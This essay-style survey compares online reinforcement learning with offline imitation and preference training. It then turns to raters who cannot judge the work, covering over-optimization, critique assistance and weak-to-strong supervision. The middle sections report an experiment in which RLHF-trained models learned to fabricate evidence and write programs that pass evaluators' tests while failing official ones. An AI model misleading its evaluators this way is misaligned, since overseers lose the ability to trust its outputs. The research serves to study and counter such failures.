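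The researchers first trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then continued training from that checkpoint with either more SFT on expert answers or PPO, using the same estimated amount of computation for each. A hand-written program scored the PPO attempts. In the card game, a correct formula earned 5 points and an illegal one lost up to 3. After a mistake, the program's message was added to the prompt and the model could try again, with a limit of five attempts.

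These are the results under the new rules, in percent. The card scores count games solved within the allowed attempts, and the navigation scores count correct individual steps:

| Task | Before | After more SFT | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

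PPO also did better than SFT on unfamiliar images. Training with PPO on cards from black suits raised the success rate on red suits from 23.6% to 41.2%, while more SFT lowered it to 13.7%. Training with PPO in New York raised the success rate in cities around the world from 16.7% to 77.8%, though that benchmark has only 18 routes.

Without the initial SFT, every PPO run failed because the base model wrote long, unstructured responses that the program couldn't score. PPO also depended on the retries. In the text card game, it gained 0.48 points under the new rule with one attempt and 5.99 points with ten. The main SFT runs had no retries in their data, but when Chu and colleagues added sequences with mistakes and checker messages, performance under the new rule still fell.

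The experiment shows that practice with true feedback can generalize better than imitation. The verifier didn't have to be learned, so the experiment doesn't test whether learning a verifier takes less data than learning a policy.

### Did imitation fail, or its training data?

In a later paper, *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), Jin, Luan and colleagues dispute how much of the result is due to SFT itself, because Chu and colleagues started from a single SFT checkpoint. They tracked many checkpoints and found that performance on unfamiliar versions of the task peaked early in SFT, then declined. Reinforcement learning recovered much of the loss but generally didn't beat the best early checkpoint, and it worked only from checkpoints within a certain range. Stopping SFT sooner might therefore have achieved much the same, but a developer can find the right moment only by testing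 on the unfamiliar versions, which may not be available in advance.

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) attribute the collapse to prompts that never changed during training. They reproduced it with GeneralPoints and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A Qwen model trained on the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right" solved 98% of familiar puzzles, but none when the prompt asked for numbers or letters instead. When the prompt asked for numbers but the scoring program accepted only the old words, the model solved 93%. This showed that it could still play but had learned to ignore the instruction about which commands to use, because that instruction had always been the same in training.

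Giving the four commands random names in each training example raised SFT's success rates with unfamiliar names to between 84% and 92%.

Fixed prompts explain why SFT failed, but not why reinforcement learning did better with prompts that were also fixed. Written reasoning may partly explain the difference. Lin, Sang and colleagues ran their own reinforcement learning on a model that had first been given brief SFT on worked reasoning, and the resulting model solved 55% to 76% of puzzles with renamed commands. A model trained only with SFT on worked reasoning, still with fixed prompts, solved 22% to 80%. Reasoning therefore seems to provide some of the robustness without reinforcement learning, but less reliably.

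### Imitating solutions or learning to verify them

Setlur and colleagues' theorem is closer to the preference case, because their verifier must be learned from limited data. They consider a model that can write up to H tokens to find an answer. It gets no reward until it reaches a correct solution and one point for every token after that, so it gets more reward for solving the problem sooner.

One learner imitates *n* correct solutions from an expert. The other receives *n* of the starting model's own attempts with their true rewards. It finds all the verifiers that fit these rewards well, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case score among them. The theorem requires three main conditions:

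- **Heterogeneity.** The starting model's solutions to the same problem vary widely in how many tokens they need.
- **Anti-concentration.** The starting model has a reasonable chance of earning clearly more than its own average on each problem.
- **Enough data.** The number of examples grows at least in proportion to H.

The expert must also stay fairly close to the starting model. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, the learners then fall short of the expert by

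```
imitation:        at least of order  H / √n   (in the worst case)
learned verifier: at most of order   H / n
```

If H and *n* are both 10,000, these rates are 100 points for imitation and 1 point for the learned verifier. If H and *n* are both a million, the rates are 1,000 points and 1 point. The difference grows in points, but as a share of the highest possible reward it falls from about 1% to 0.1%.

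Imitation is inefficient here because the learner has to reproduce the expert's whole mixture of long and short solutions, while a learner that uses a verifier only has to find good ones. Setlur and colleagues state that they don't assume verification is easier to learn than generation. Their theorem therefore gives a different reason to learn a verifier and doesn't directly support the hypothesis of Swamy and colleagues. We can also conclude little about DPO from the theorem, because DPO uses verdicts on responses and so isn't an imitation method in the theorem's sense. The theorem's two learners also receive different data, whereas DPO and RLHF can be trained on the same data.

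In experiments on the MATH benchmark, Setlur and colleagues used best-of-N sampling with a learned verifier in place of reinforcement learning, to save computation. They trained the imitating models on sequences of wrong attempts followed by a correct one. With 16,384 training samples, best-of-N used tokens about eight times as efficiently as imitation. With a budget of 4,096 tokens, it used training data about six times as efficiently. At equal token budgets, best-of-N also did better than s1, a model trained to imitate the reasoning of Google's Gemini. But imitation did better on problems where the starting model's solutions varied little, as one would expect from the theory.

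Other theoretical work makes a more direct case for learning the verifier. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) describes a result by Joshi and colleagues, who study learning from correct demonstrations alone. They prove that standard imitation can fail to maximize the share of correct answers, and propose learning the verifier from the demonstrations instead. Their algorithm is generally too slow to run. *Entropy Regularization* keeps imitation but adds an entropy term to the loss, and reports substantially more correct answers with almost no overhead. So a weakness in the standard imitation loss is not necessarily a reason to switch to reinforcement learning.

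### Matching the amount of data

Reinforcement learning usually trains on far more responses than SFT. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how much this matters by training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematical problems and testing it on 12 other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning with an answer checker raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. It used eight responses per problem, while ordinary SFT used one correct response.

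SFT with one response per problem matched reinforcement learning in mathematics but did worse on the other tasks. The researchers then enlarged the SFT dataset:

| SFT data | Examples | Performance on other reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One correct response per problem | about 15,000 | clearly below reinforcement learning |
| Same, but only problems solved during reinforcement learning | about 10,000 | better, with fewer examples |
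| As many correct responses as reinforcement learning produced | about 39,000 | slightly below reinforcement learning |
| As many responses in total, including incorrect ones | about 138,000 | comparable to reinforcement learning |

In the last dataset, about 98,000 responses had wrong final answers, and SFT trained the model to imitate them as if they were right. Hou and colleagues suggest that these responses still contain useful intermediate steps. The improvement is hard to attribute to verification, since the extra examples had all failed the check.

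With one response per problem, SFT also generalized better when the responses came from the model already trained with reinforcement learning (RL) than when they came from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. Tang and colleagues similarly found that offline training works best when its data include responses from the starting policy. With the large dataset, SFT on a mixture of 90% responses from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B beat RL.

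So SFT can catch up, but its best data came from a model already trained online. Tang and colleagues saw something similar on preference data, where training a model to imitate the preferred responses from a saved online run worked nearly as well as the run itself.

Some of the differences in Hou and colleagues' averages may also reflect how the models format their answers. On MMLU-Pro, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 45.7, while the model trained with SFT on Qwen3-14B's responses scored 1.1. Guessing among ten options would score about 10, so the SFT model probably often failed to give an answer in a format that could be scored.

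Comparisons with other controls also give mixed results. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) compared SFT and GRPO using the same Qwen3-14B base model, questions, batch size and number of updates. SFT did better on five reasoning benchmarks, and results on general abilities were mixed. The paper doesn't claim a general advantage for SFT, because total computation differed and GRPO is sensitive to reward design.

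Imitation can still badly damage a model when the training data are one-sided. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), SFT on counterexamples alone reduced a model's success at recognizing true theorems from 27% to zero. Reinforcement learning from that checkpoint, with a symbolic checker that rewarded only the outcome, raised it to 65%. Adding true theorems to the SFT data might have prevented the collapse.

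The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that poor generalization after SFT may come from unfavourable training conditions. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that RL generalizes better in models that process images and text, but proposes to close the gap by filtering the SFT data.

### Does the advantage grow with longer tasks?

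Swamy and colleagues predict a larger online advantage on tasks that need longer planning, such as multi-turn dialogue, work by AI agents and robotics. In these tasks, the policy has to account for more of what follows each choice, while the reward may remain simple. They tested only shorter outputs, by cutting summaries to two words, and left longer tasks to future work.

The Sokoban experiments of Lin, Sang and colleagues bear on this prediction, since pushing a box into a corner can make a puzzle unsolvable many moves later. All methods trained on a small grid with one box. The figures are success rates in percent for the Qwen model:

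| Puzzle | SFT, answers only | SFT, worked reasoning and varied prompts | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 grid, one box (familiar) | 98 | 100 | 90 |
| 10×10 grid, one box | 64 | 74 | 34 |
| 6×6 grid, two boxes | 35 | 58 | 36 |
| 10×10 grid, two boxes | 19 | 40 | 10 |

The better version of SFT led reinforcement learning by 10 points on familiar puzzles and by 22 to 40 on harder ones, the opposite of what the prediction suggests. However, these runs rewarded the model for choosing the same next move as an expert, not for solving the puzzle, so reinforcement learning had little opportunity to discover long plans. The worked reasoning also came from a Qwen3-8B model already trained on the task with reinforcement learning, and the researchers kept only its correct responses. In GeneralPoints, when the number of cards increased from four to five, reinforcement learning led by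 14 points with a Llama model but trailed by 7 with Qwen.

A toy experiment by Setlur and colleagues fits the prediction better. The model had to produce a hidden sequence of five tokens somewhere in its response. As the token budget increased, SFT fell further behind the expert, while reinforcement learning with a learned verifier stayed close to it over a much wider range of budgets. But the solution was always five tokens long, so a larger budget gave the model more room to search without requiring a longer plan. At the highest budgets, reinforcement learning also began to fall behind, probably because the verifier judged longer responses less accurately and the policy exploited its mistakes.

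The choice of measure can also create the predicted pattern. In the text version of Chu and colleagues' navigation task, PPO raised per-step accuracy under the new rule from 80.8% to 91.8%, a gain of 11 percentage points. If errors were independent, the chance of completing a ten-step route would rise from about 12% to 43%, a gain of about 31 points from the same individual decisions. Very hard tasks can instead hide a gain. In the image version, neither PPO nor SFT completed more than 1% of routes under the new rule.

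A direct test would compare offline and online DPO, with a reward model trained on the same comparisons, on tasks that require increasingly many steps but have equally simple rewards. It should report accuracy per step as well as success on the whole task. Poor coverage would also make the gap widen as responses get longer. Training offline DPO on pairs sampled from the starting policy at every length would help to separate the two explanations.

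## What do the explanations imply when raters cannot judge the work?

For many tasks, developers have no automatic checker, and their raters can't reliably tell good work from bad. Most of the rival explanations predict that, for these tasks, online training will keep raising the scores raters give, whether or not the work improves. It could do more damage than offline training because it is better at finding whatever raters reward.

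### An example of rater error

Suppose a model answers hard questions for raters who have little time, and β is 0.5. Its answers fall into three groups, and the example treats each group as a single response:

| Answer | Reference probability | Rated reward | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.20 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Persuasive but wrong | 0.05 | 2 | 0.55 |
| All others | 0.75 | 0 | 0.15 |

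The formula for the optimal policy multiplies the probability of a sound answer by exp(1/0.5), or 7.4, and the probability of a persuasive wrong answer by exp(2/0.5), or 54.6. After the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the policy gives persuasive wrong answers 55% of the time.

Training raises the average rated reward from 0.30 to 1.40, which would look like a great success. Sound answers also become more common, but their share of the answers that raters score above zero falls from 80% to 35%.

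Exact offline training reaches the same policy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these ratings mean that raters prefer the persuasive wrong answer to the sound one 73% of the time. DPO fits that preference when its implicit rewards for the two answers differ by 1, as they do under the optimal policy (1.20 and 0.20). So neither reinforcement learning nor DPO protects against rater error at the exact optimum.

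The outcome also depends on how far training moves the policy:

| β | Sound (%) | Persuasive but wrong (%) | Average rated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20 | 5 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 33 | 22 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 55 | 1.40 |
| 0.25 | 7 | 93 | 1.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 99.98 | 2.00 |

The share of sound answers peaks at 34%, when β is about 0.74, then collapses while the rated reward keeps rising. This is over-optimization, even though the reward model reproduces the ratings perfectly.

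### What each explanation predicts

If online training does better because it makes the optimum easier to reach, a weaker method may be safer when raters cannot judge the work. Suppose an offline run with β = 0.5 stops early, at the policy that would be optimal for β = 1. That policy writes slightly more sound answers than the exact optimum for β = 0.5, and less than half as many persuasive wrong ones.

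Under the coverage explanation, it is less clear which route does better. Online training corrects drift towards answers the judge dislikes, but not towards answers the judge overrates. In offline training, if the dataset contains no persuasive wrong answers, the DPO loss doesn't determine how often the policy writes them, so they could become more or less common. Exploration would make matters worse if the same raters label the new answers, because it helps the policy find persuasive errors that the reference policy rarely makes.

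A reward model that generalizes better could help or harm, depending on whether raters' mistakes are random or consistent. Suppose raters pick the worse of two answers 30% of the time, at random. The better answer still wins 70% of comparisons, so with enough data the reward model ranks it first and becomes more reliable than any single rater. But if raters consistently prefer answers with invented statistics, a reward model that generalizes well will learn to reward invented statistics in any wording, and more comparisons would reinforce the error. A reward model too limited to represent this pattern might do less harm, so misspecification could be useful.

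Under the hypothesis that checking is easier than writing, the outcome depends on the standard raters apply. If that standard is too complex for the reward model to learn easily, the advantage of online training should shrink, as it did when Swamy and colleagues scored summaries against a hidden text. But hurried raters may apply a simple standard, such as whether an answer sounds confident and cites evidence. The reward model can learn such a standard from few comparisons, so online training would keep its advantage in ratings while true quality stagnated or fell.

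### Higher approval without more correct answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether standard RLHF has this effect on real people. They used two tasks that have known correct answers but take effort to check. In one, a model based on Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, a model based on DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic problems.

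The researchers trained both models with PPO. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and the other on general comparisons from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human evaluations of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. This imitated their evaluators, who mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, compared with 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

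The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and ten students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. They judged outputs for 250 questions from each dataset without knowing whether an output came from before or after RLHF. They could consult the passage or run their own tests, and they earned more for correct verdicts. All figures are percentages or percentage points:

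| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows that the wrong answers became more convincing. In the first run, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

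Evaluators used the full three minutes for questions both before and after RLHF, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so lack of effort doesn't explain their errors. The trained models' mistakes had become harder to detect. On questions, the models made up more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Before RLHF, wrong programs typically failed the evaluator's first test, while afterwards some passed every test the evaluator wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its error was easier to spot.

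When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. So the optimizer could improve the work when the reward was right. A reward model that generalized badly can't explain the programming result either, because the reward came from running two tests. The problem was that a program could pass those tests without being correct.

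The experiment doesn't include offline DPO, so it can't show whether online training misleads people more than offline training does. To find out, researchers could train policies online and offline on the same hurried human judgments, then compare their approval rates and correctness at equal KL divergence from the starting policy.

The problem may also be hard to detect from a model's internal activations. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that takes these activations as input, but it did little better than guessing on the models in their experiment. Similar probes had been almost perfect at detecting flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them.

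### Critiques that help raters

Developers can also try to improve the ratings. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned OpenAI models to point out flaws in summaries. In one example, a summary describes a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and a useful critique points out that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game.

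To test the critiques, labelers wrote summaries that each contained a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw. Other labelers then looked for problems, either alone or with eight critiques from the model. They found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the critiques, with a standard error of five points on each figure. The labelers who wrote the summaries judged 71% of the assisted labelers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for unassisted labelers, so the critiques didn't seem to make labelers accept many bad criticisms.

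The example of rater error gives a sense of what this improvement might be worth. Suppose that raters give a persuasive wrong answer 0 when they find its flaw and 2 otherwise, and that the reward model learns the average. With β at 0.5, the results are:

| Flaws found | Average reward of persuasive wrong answers | Persuasive but wrong (%) | Sound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.00 | 55 | 30 |
| 27% | 1.46 | 29 | 47 |
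| 45% | 1.10 | 17 | 55 |

Better detection helps a lot at this β. But at a detection rate of 45%, a persuasive wrong answer still gets a slightly higher reward than a sound one, so with a small enough β the policy would again write mostly wrong answers. Stronger optimization favours sound answers only when raters catch more than half of the flaws. That threshold depends on the chosen rewards, and the calculation assumes that the flaws stay equally easy to find. In practice, training would favour the flaws that both the raters and the critique model miss.

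The summaries were also not especially hard for people to judge. Saunders and colleagues see the experiment as a proof of concept and acknowledge that labelers will be less reliable on harder tasks.

#### Knowing that something is wrong and explaining it

Saunders and colleagues also compared how well a model writes answers, judges them and explains what is wrong with them. They had the model write two answers to a question and tried two ways of choosing between them. The first used the model's own estimate of whether each answer had a flaw (discrimination). In the second, the model critiqued each answer, and a human or, on artificial tasks, a program rated how serious a flaw the critique revealed (critique). They measured how much each method improved on picking an answer at random.

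Both methods generally helped, except when the model couldn't do the task at all. Discrimination beat critique on summaries and logic puzzles, but critique did better on addition and reading comprehension. The gap on summaries did not change much as models became more capable.

Saunders and colleagues infer that even large models may detect flaws that they don't explain. If so, a reward model could give a correct verdict that no rater can confirm. But a discriminator can also succeed for poor reasons. Saunders and colleagues suggest, for example, that it might recognize a careless labeler's writing style without detecting any mistake in the summary. A developer who sees only the verdict can't tell these cases apart.

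### Learning from a weaker supervisor

A strong model might also learn to do better than the people who label its training data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) studies this by training a strong model on labels from a weaker one, which stands in for human raters. It tests how much of the strong model's ability those labels can bring out. Pretraining may have already given the strong model the ability to do the task, in which case imperfect labels could be enough to show it what to do. But the strong model might instead learn to reproduce the weak model's mistakes.

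*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on this kind of training. The weak model has to generalize well and be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. The strong model must stop training before it overfits the weak labels. In one setting, and under certain assumptions, the paper proves that the strong model's error is lower than the weak model's by at least the amount the two disagree, so a strong model that copies the weak one perfectly gains nothing. If the weak model's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, the strong model's error is at most 0.20.

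These results make the generalization account of the online advantage somewhat more hopeful, since a reward model might also surpass its raters. But a reward model in online training has to score outputs that training has selected because they exploit its errors, a problem that doesn't arise when a weak model labels a fixed dataset. The warning against excessive training fits the example of rater error, where sound answers become rarer once optimization passes a certain point.

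### Proofs, tests and independent checkers

More recent proposals are meant to change what people have to check. *LLM verification* (2025) contrasts claims that take little effort to check, such as whether code passes a specific test, with claims that take much more, such as whether the code does everything its specification requires. It predicts that language models will be most useful for checking the second kind. It recommends asking a model to verify its own work by writing tests, preparing a checklist for an independent model, or writing a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

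*Asking the Right Question* (2026) makes a stronger case for formal proofs. It responds to OpenAI's May 2026 report that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. The paper argues that informal expert review won't keep up as models' arguments become increasingly superhuman. A formal proof would let people rely on a result without following the whole argument.

Formal proof checking removes one source of rater error, because a persuasive but invalid proof fails the check. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what people meant, and *Asking the Right Question* suggests that knowing what a human wants may be inseparable from being human. Formal proof also doesn't help much with work such as summaries or policy advice, where nobody can write down exactly what makes an answer good. Both pieces argue for these methods, but neither measures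 how much they improve human judgments of such work.

### Is evaluation generally easier than generation?

Hopes for assisted evaluation often rest on the broader claim that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Jan Leike, who co-authored the critique experiments at OpenAI, defends this claim in a 2022 post, *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. His examples include mathematical puzzles, spectators who can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers who can compare phones without being able to build one.

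His most detailed example is peer review at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet two committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. But committees can agree without being accurate. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, and real committees might agree because the same persuasive but flawed papers impress both.

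Leike accepts that evaluating work is not always easier than producing it. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than recognizing the dog from the encrypted data. He also warns that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate, and he expects models to learn to fool human evaluators at some point. His plan requires evaluation to stay easier only long enough for AI systems to do useful research on alignment, the problem of making them act as people intend. He adds that if this research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, human researchers would also struggle to convince each other.

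John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that checking solutions seems easier than producing them because of a biased selection of problems. Computer scientists usually study the question for problems in NP, roughly those whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Writing one is trivial, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it stops.

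Several replies object that this compares writing one easy program with checking all programs. A customer who wants a program that stops can reject any that is too complicated to understand, or ask for a proof that it stops. This is a good answer when the customer knows they don't understand something. It doesn't help with work that seems clear and correct but isn't, like the arguments that misled Wen and colleagues' evaluators.

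Wentworth returns to the subject in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, which contrasts his views with those of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. He believes most of the goods in his house have flaws he didn't notice when he bought them and that would have been worth paying to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix what customers don't notice. He expects the same problem when people delegate alignment research to AI systems, because the people delegating don't know what they want or which features to look at. Still, he thinks there is a significant chance that delegation will work for most alignment research.

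One reply is that people are still far better off buying imperfect goods than making everything themselves. Another is that well-reviewed products often contain clever ideas that buyers never notice, so hidden qualities can be good as well as bad. These replies defend the claim that evaluation is easier than generation. Wentworth's examples mainly show that evaluation can be unreliable, which is compatible with that claim.

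Whether preference training improves the policy depends on how reliable the raters' judgments are. The raters in the example might find writing a sound answer a hundred times harder than comparing two answers, but if they still prefer the persuasive wrong answer, training will make such answers more common. Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis depends on how hard it is to learn to judge answers compared with learning to write them. It could therefore explain why online training earns higher ratings, but that would not show that the ratings are right.

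### Confirming a flaw and ruling one out

Recognizing a good answer is different from detecting a hidden flaw. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, though anyone can quickly check whether it works. But a visitor who sees that the pages load can't tell whether the site leaks passwords.

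A critic can make a hidden flaw much easier to judge. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike explains that if one model writes a large program and another points out a possible bug, he can check that bug far more easily than he could find it himself. In the discussion of Wentworth's first post, one participant argues that people can usually confirm a security flaw once someone shows it to them, even if it was very hard to find.

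Another participant replies that this doesn't show when to stop looking. People who keep fixing the problems an AI system names still have no reason to trust it when it says that none remain. Confirming a flaw in a 1,000-line program may require reading only a few lines, while ruling out flaws requires checking every line and how the lines interact. Even with the critiques, the labelers in Saunders and colleagues' study missed more than half of the planted flaws.

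Wentworth adds that not knowing of any undetectable flaws is weak evidence that there are none, since people wouldn't notice them. The reply is to test how well people find flaws in areas where the flaws can eventually be confirmed. In software, for example, someone who claims to have found a vulnerability can prove it by attacking the system. Researchers can also measure whether a flaw takes one, ten or a hundred hours to find.

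Training makes hidden flaws relatively more common even if raters never prefer them. Suppose 20% of a model's answers have a flaw that raters notice, 5% have one they miss, and the rest are sound. If training removes every answer with a noticeable flaw and leaves the others in proportion, raters will see no flaws, but the share of answers with a hidden flaw will have risen from 5% to 6.25%.
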